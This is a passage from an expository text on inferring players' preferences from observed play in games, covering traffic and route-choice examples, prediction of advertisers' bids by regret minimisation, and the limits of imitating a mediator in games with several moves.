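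The losses are hard to interpret. Waugh and colleagues report that treating all outcomes as equally likely would give a loss of about 6.8 in all the new games. With 16,384 outcomes, that loss should be 14 in bits or 9.7 in natural logarithms. It should also be higher in two of the games, because one adds an eighth driver, which raises the number of outcomes to 65,536, and the other adds a fifth route, which raises it to 78,125. They may have made an error in the calculation or defined the outcomes differently without stating it. The ranking of the two methods is more reliable than the size of the gap between them.

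Waugh and colleagues describe the fuel shortage as a change in the drivers' reward function that makes fuel more important. If fuel matters more because its price rose, the observer can multiply the fuel feature by the new price and keep the old weights. If the drivers' tastes changed instead, the observer could not detect the change from the old record, and the assumption of constant preferences would be false.

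The drivers in these tests were again simulated. Waugh and colleagues say the results show the benefit of learning utility weights, but their method carried over constraints from the old game without identifying one set of weights. A more direct test would estimate the weights, compute an equilibrium of the new game and compare its accuracy with that of the carried-over constraints.

### When the traffic light fails

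An observer needs to know the weights to predict play after some changes to a game, but not after others. If a city adjusts the traffic light of record A so that one road gets 70 per cent of the green time, drivers who like getting through and dislike crashing will obey the new timing whatever the ratio between those two weights. The observer can therefore predict their behaviour without knowing the ratio.

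If the light breaks and the drivers settle into the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each goes with probability $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the harm of a crash relative to the value of getting through. Any positive $k$ fits the old play perfectly, but the predictions for the broken light vary widely with $k$. The last column assumes that the city also fines both drivers after a crash, by an amount worth five times as much to them as getting through.

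| Crash cost | Each driver goes | Meetings with a crash | With the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The fine prevents 23 crashes in every 100 meetings if the cost is 1, but fewer than one if the cost is 10. The city cannot tell from the record of the working light which cost applies.

Transfer rationality does not solve this problem. Drivers who care only about avoiding crashes, or only about getting through, have no regret at the working light, so multiplying that regret by $\kappa$ gives zero however large $\kappa$ is. The prediction for the broken light therefore cannot include crashes or meetings in which both drivers stop. Without slack or a limit on the weights, the method rules out the mixed equilibrium no matter how bad a crash is. With slack it can predict some crashes, but how many depends on the penalty the observer chose.

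With $\kappa = 1$, the only prediction left is that the drivers will keep taking turns as if the light still worked. The game's table is the same with or without the light, so the method cannot detect that the drivers have lost their means of coordination. If the observer adds the requirement that the drivers choose independently, no prediction satisfies the constraints until $\kappa$ reaches 2. One possible prediction is then that one driver always goes and the other always stops.

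This prediction may even be right. If drivers adopt the custom that traffic on the wider road goes first, there are no crashes and the value of $k$ again doesn't matter. An observer who knows $k$ exactly would still have to find out whether such a custom exists. Predicting play in a changed game requires knowing something about how the players will coordinate, and sometimes also about their weights.

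### Predicting advertisers' bids

The Bing data described earlier provide a test in which the players' circumstances change. Noti and Syrgkanis used them to try to predict each advertiser's bids hour by hour. Those bids depend on how quickly the advertiser adjusts as well as on what a click is worth to it. Suppose two advertisers value clicks equally and both bid 2.00 when the best bid rises to 2.50. One may move to 2.50 within the hour and the other over several days.

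They therefore estimated the value per click by the regret-weighted average and combined it with a rule for how bids change. Their main rule was online gradient descent,

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta\, \frac{d}{db}\, u_t(b_t \mid v),$$

where $b_t$ is the bid in hour $t$, $v$ is the value per click and $u_t$ is what each bid would have earned in that hour. The advertiser bids more if a slightly higher bid would have earned more in the last hour, and less if it would have earned less. The step size $\eta$, which sets how fast the advertiser reacts, is the one that best fits that advertiser's past bids.

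The first test used the first 90 per cent of each advertiser's hours to predict bids in the remaining 10 per cent, about 20 hours on average. In the second, the methods learned only from bids made at night and predicted bids for the 12 hours of a day on which the advertiser bid more. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the actual bid, excluding extreme cases.

| Method | Ordinary hours | From night to day |
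|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best response to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Random forest | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Linear model | 10.7% | 22.1% |
| Prophet | 11.4% | 19.1% |
| Neural network | 11.7% | 22.6% |

The last four methods use no economic theory. Three predict each bid from the two before it, and the fourth, Facebook's forecasting program Prophet, fits trends and daily cycles. In ordinary hours, the random forest and the linear model were significantly more accurate than gradient descent. After the change from night to day, gradient descent was significantly more accurate than all four.

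Part of its advantage came from better information. The economic methods used data on how clicks and costs had changed up to the previous hour, while the other four used only bids and times. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave the neural network the click and cost data too, it went from the least accurate method in the second test to almost as accurate as gradient descent. The result therefore shows that current market data are useful for prediction after a change, but it is weaker evidence that advertisers minimise regret.

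The comparison with best response used the same market data and is more informative about behaviour. Advertisers don't jump to the bid that would have been best an hour ago. A method that best-responds, but with a penalty for moving far from the previous bid, had an error of 11.8 per cent in ordinary hours, about the same as gradient descent. Choosing the best bid for the whole history, without that penalty, had an error of 23.8 per cent. Gradual adjustment therefore seems to matter more for prediction than a long memory.

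The change from night to day is also mild, and most advertisers had been through it many times. It was hard for the forecasting methods because Noti and Syrgkanis withheld all daytime bids from training and selected days with unusually high bids. An observer with ordinary records would know how an advertiser usually bids during the day.

A new auction rule would be a harder test, and Alaei and colleagues explain why companies find it difficult to measure how advertisers respond to one. Simulations usually replay old bids under the new rule, which assumes that advertisers don't respond. Experiments typically apply the new rule to a random sample of at most 1 per cent of auctions. If the rule raises an advertiser's costs by 10 per cent in those auctions, its total costs barely change, so the advertiser is unlikely to notice. It is practically impossible to apply the rule to some advertisers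 and not others, because they compete in the same auctions.

### Games with several moves

In games with several moves, even a perfect prediction of what players normally do may give little information about their regret. Suppose the two people who always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma play 100 rounds. Their record of play is the same whether a single defection would end cooperation for good or the other player would go on cooperating regardless. In the first case, the most a player could gain is 2, by defecting in the last round. In the second, a player could gain 200 by defecting in every round.

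This problem doesn't arise in a single-move game, because the observer calculates regret by holding the other players' recorded actions fixed. It also doesn't arise with a lone decision-maker. Tang and colleagues show that two policies with the same total payoff then always have the same regret, because both are compared with the same optimum.

They study a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns to recommend actions by copying an earlier mediator, whom they call the expert. Write $V(\sigma)$ for a player's total payoff when everyone follows the expert's recommendations, $V(\sigma, f)$ for the payoff when this player deviates by $f$ and the others obey, and $\hat\sigma$ for the copy. The gain from deviating under the copy has three parts:

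$$V(\hat\sigma, f) - V(\hat\sigma) = \bigl[V(\hat\sigma, f) - V(\sigma, f)\bigr] + \bigl[V(\sigma, f) - V(\sigma)\bigr] + \bigl[V(\sigma) - V(\hat\sigma)\bigr].$$

The last bracket is zero if the copy reproduces the expert's normal results. The middle bracket is what the player could already have gained under the expert. The first bracket depends on what the copy and the expert would each recommend after the deviation, and a record of obedient players contains no information about this.

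Tang and colleagues prove that the first part can be very large. In their example, two players share the same payoffs over $H$ steps, and the expert's recommendations keep them on a path that pays nothing. If player 1 leaves this path at the start, the expert recommends an action to player 2 that makes any further deviation by player 1 worthless. The copy recommends a different action, which lets player 1 deviate again to reach a path that pays 1 in almost every step. Normal play and its payoffs are the same under both mediators, but regret is zero under the expert and $H - 2$ under the copy. More data would not help, because the players never reach the situation where the mediators differ.

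They propose two remedies. The first requires that every situation make up at least a share $\beta$ of the record. Simple imitation then works, but its extra regret can be of order $\epsilon u H/\beta$, where $\epsilon$ is the copy's average error in the recorded situations and $u$ is the largest loss one wrong step can cause. If the rarest situation makes up a thousandth of the record, the bound is a thousand times larger than $\epsilon u H$. Their first algorithm removes the factor $1/\beta$ by giving more weight to errors in situations that deviations would make common, but it still needs examples of every situation.

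The second remedy is to query the expert for the recommendations it would make after each possible deviation, which also reduces the extra regret to order $\epsilon u H$. This is feasible if the expert is an older version of the same app. Tang and colleagues prove these guarantees but leave practical versions of both algorithms to future work.

An observer usually can't question ordinary players in this way, and their answers about how they would respond to a betrayal might be unreliable. Occasional mistakes in the record are therefore useful. If one of the two cooperating players defects once by accident, the observer can learn from the next few rounds whether the other retaliates, which they couldn't learn from a hundred rounds of perfect cooperation.
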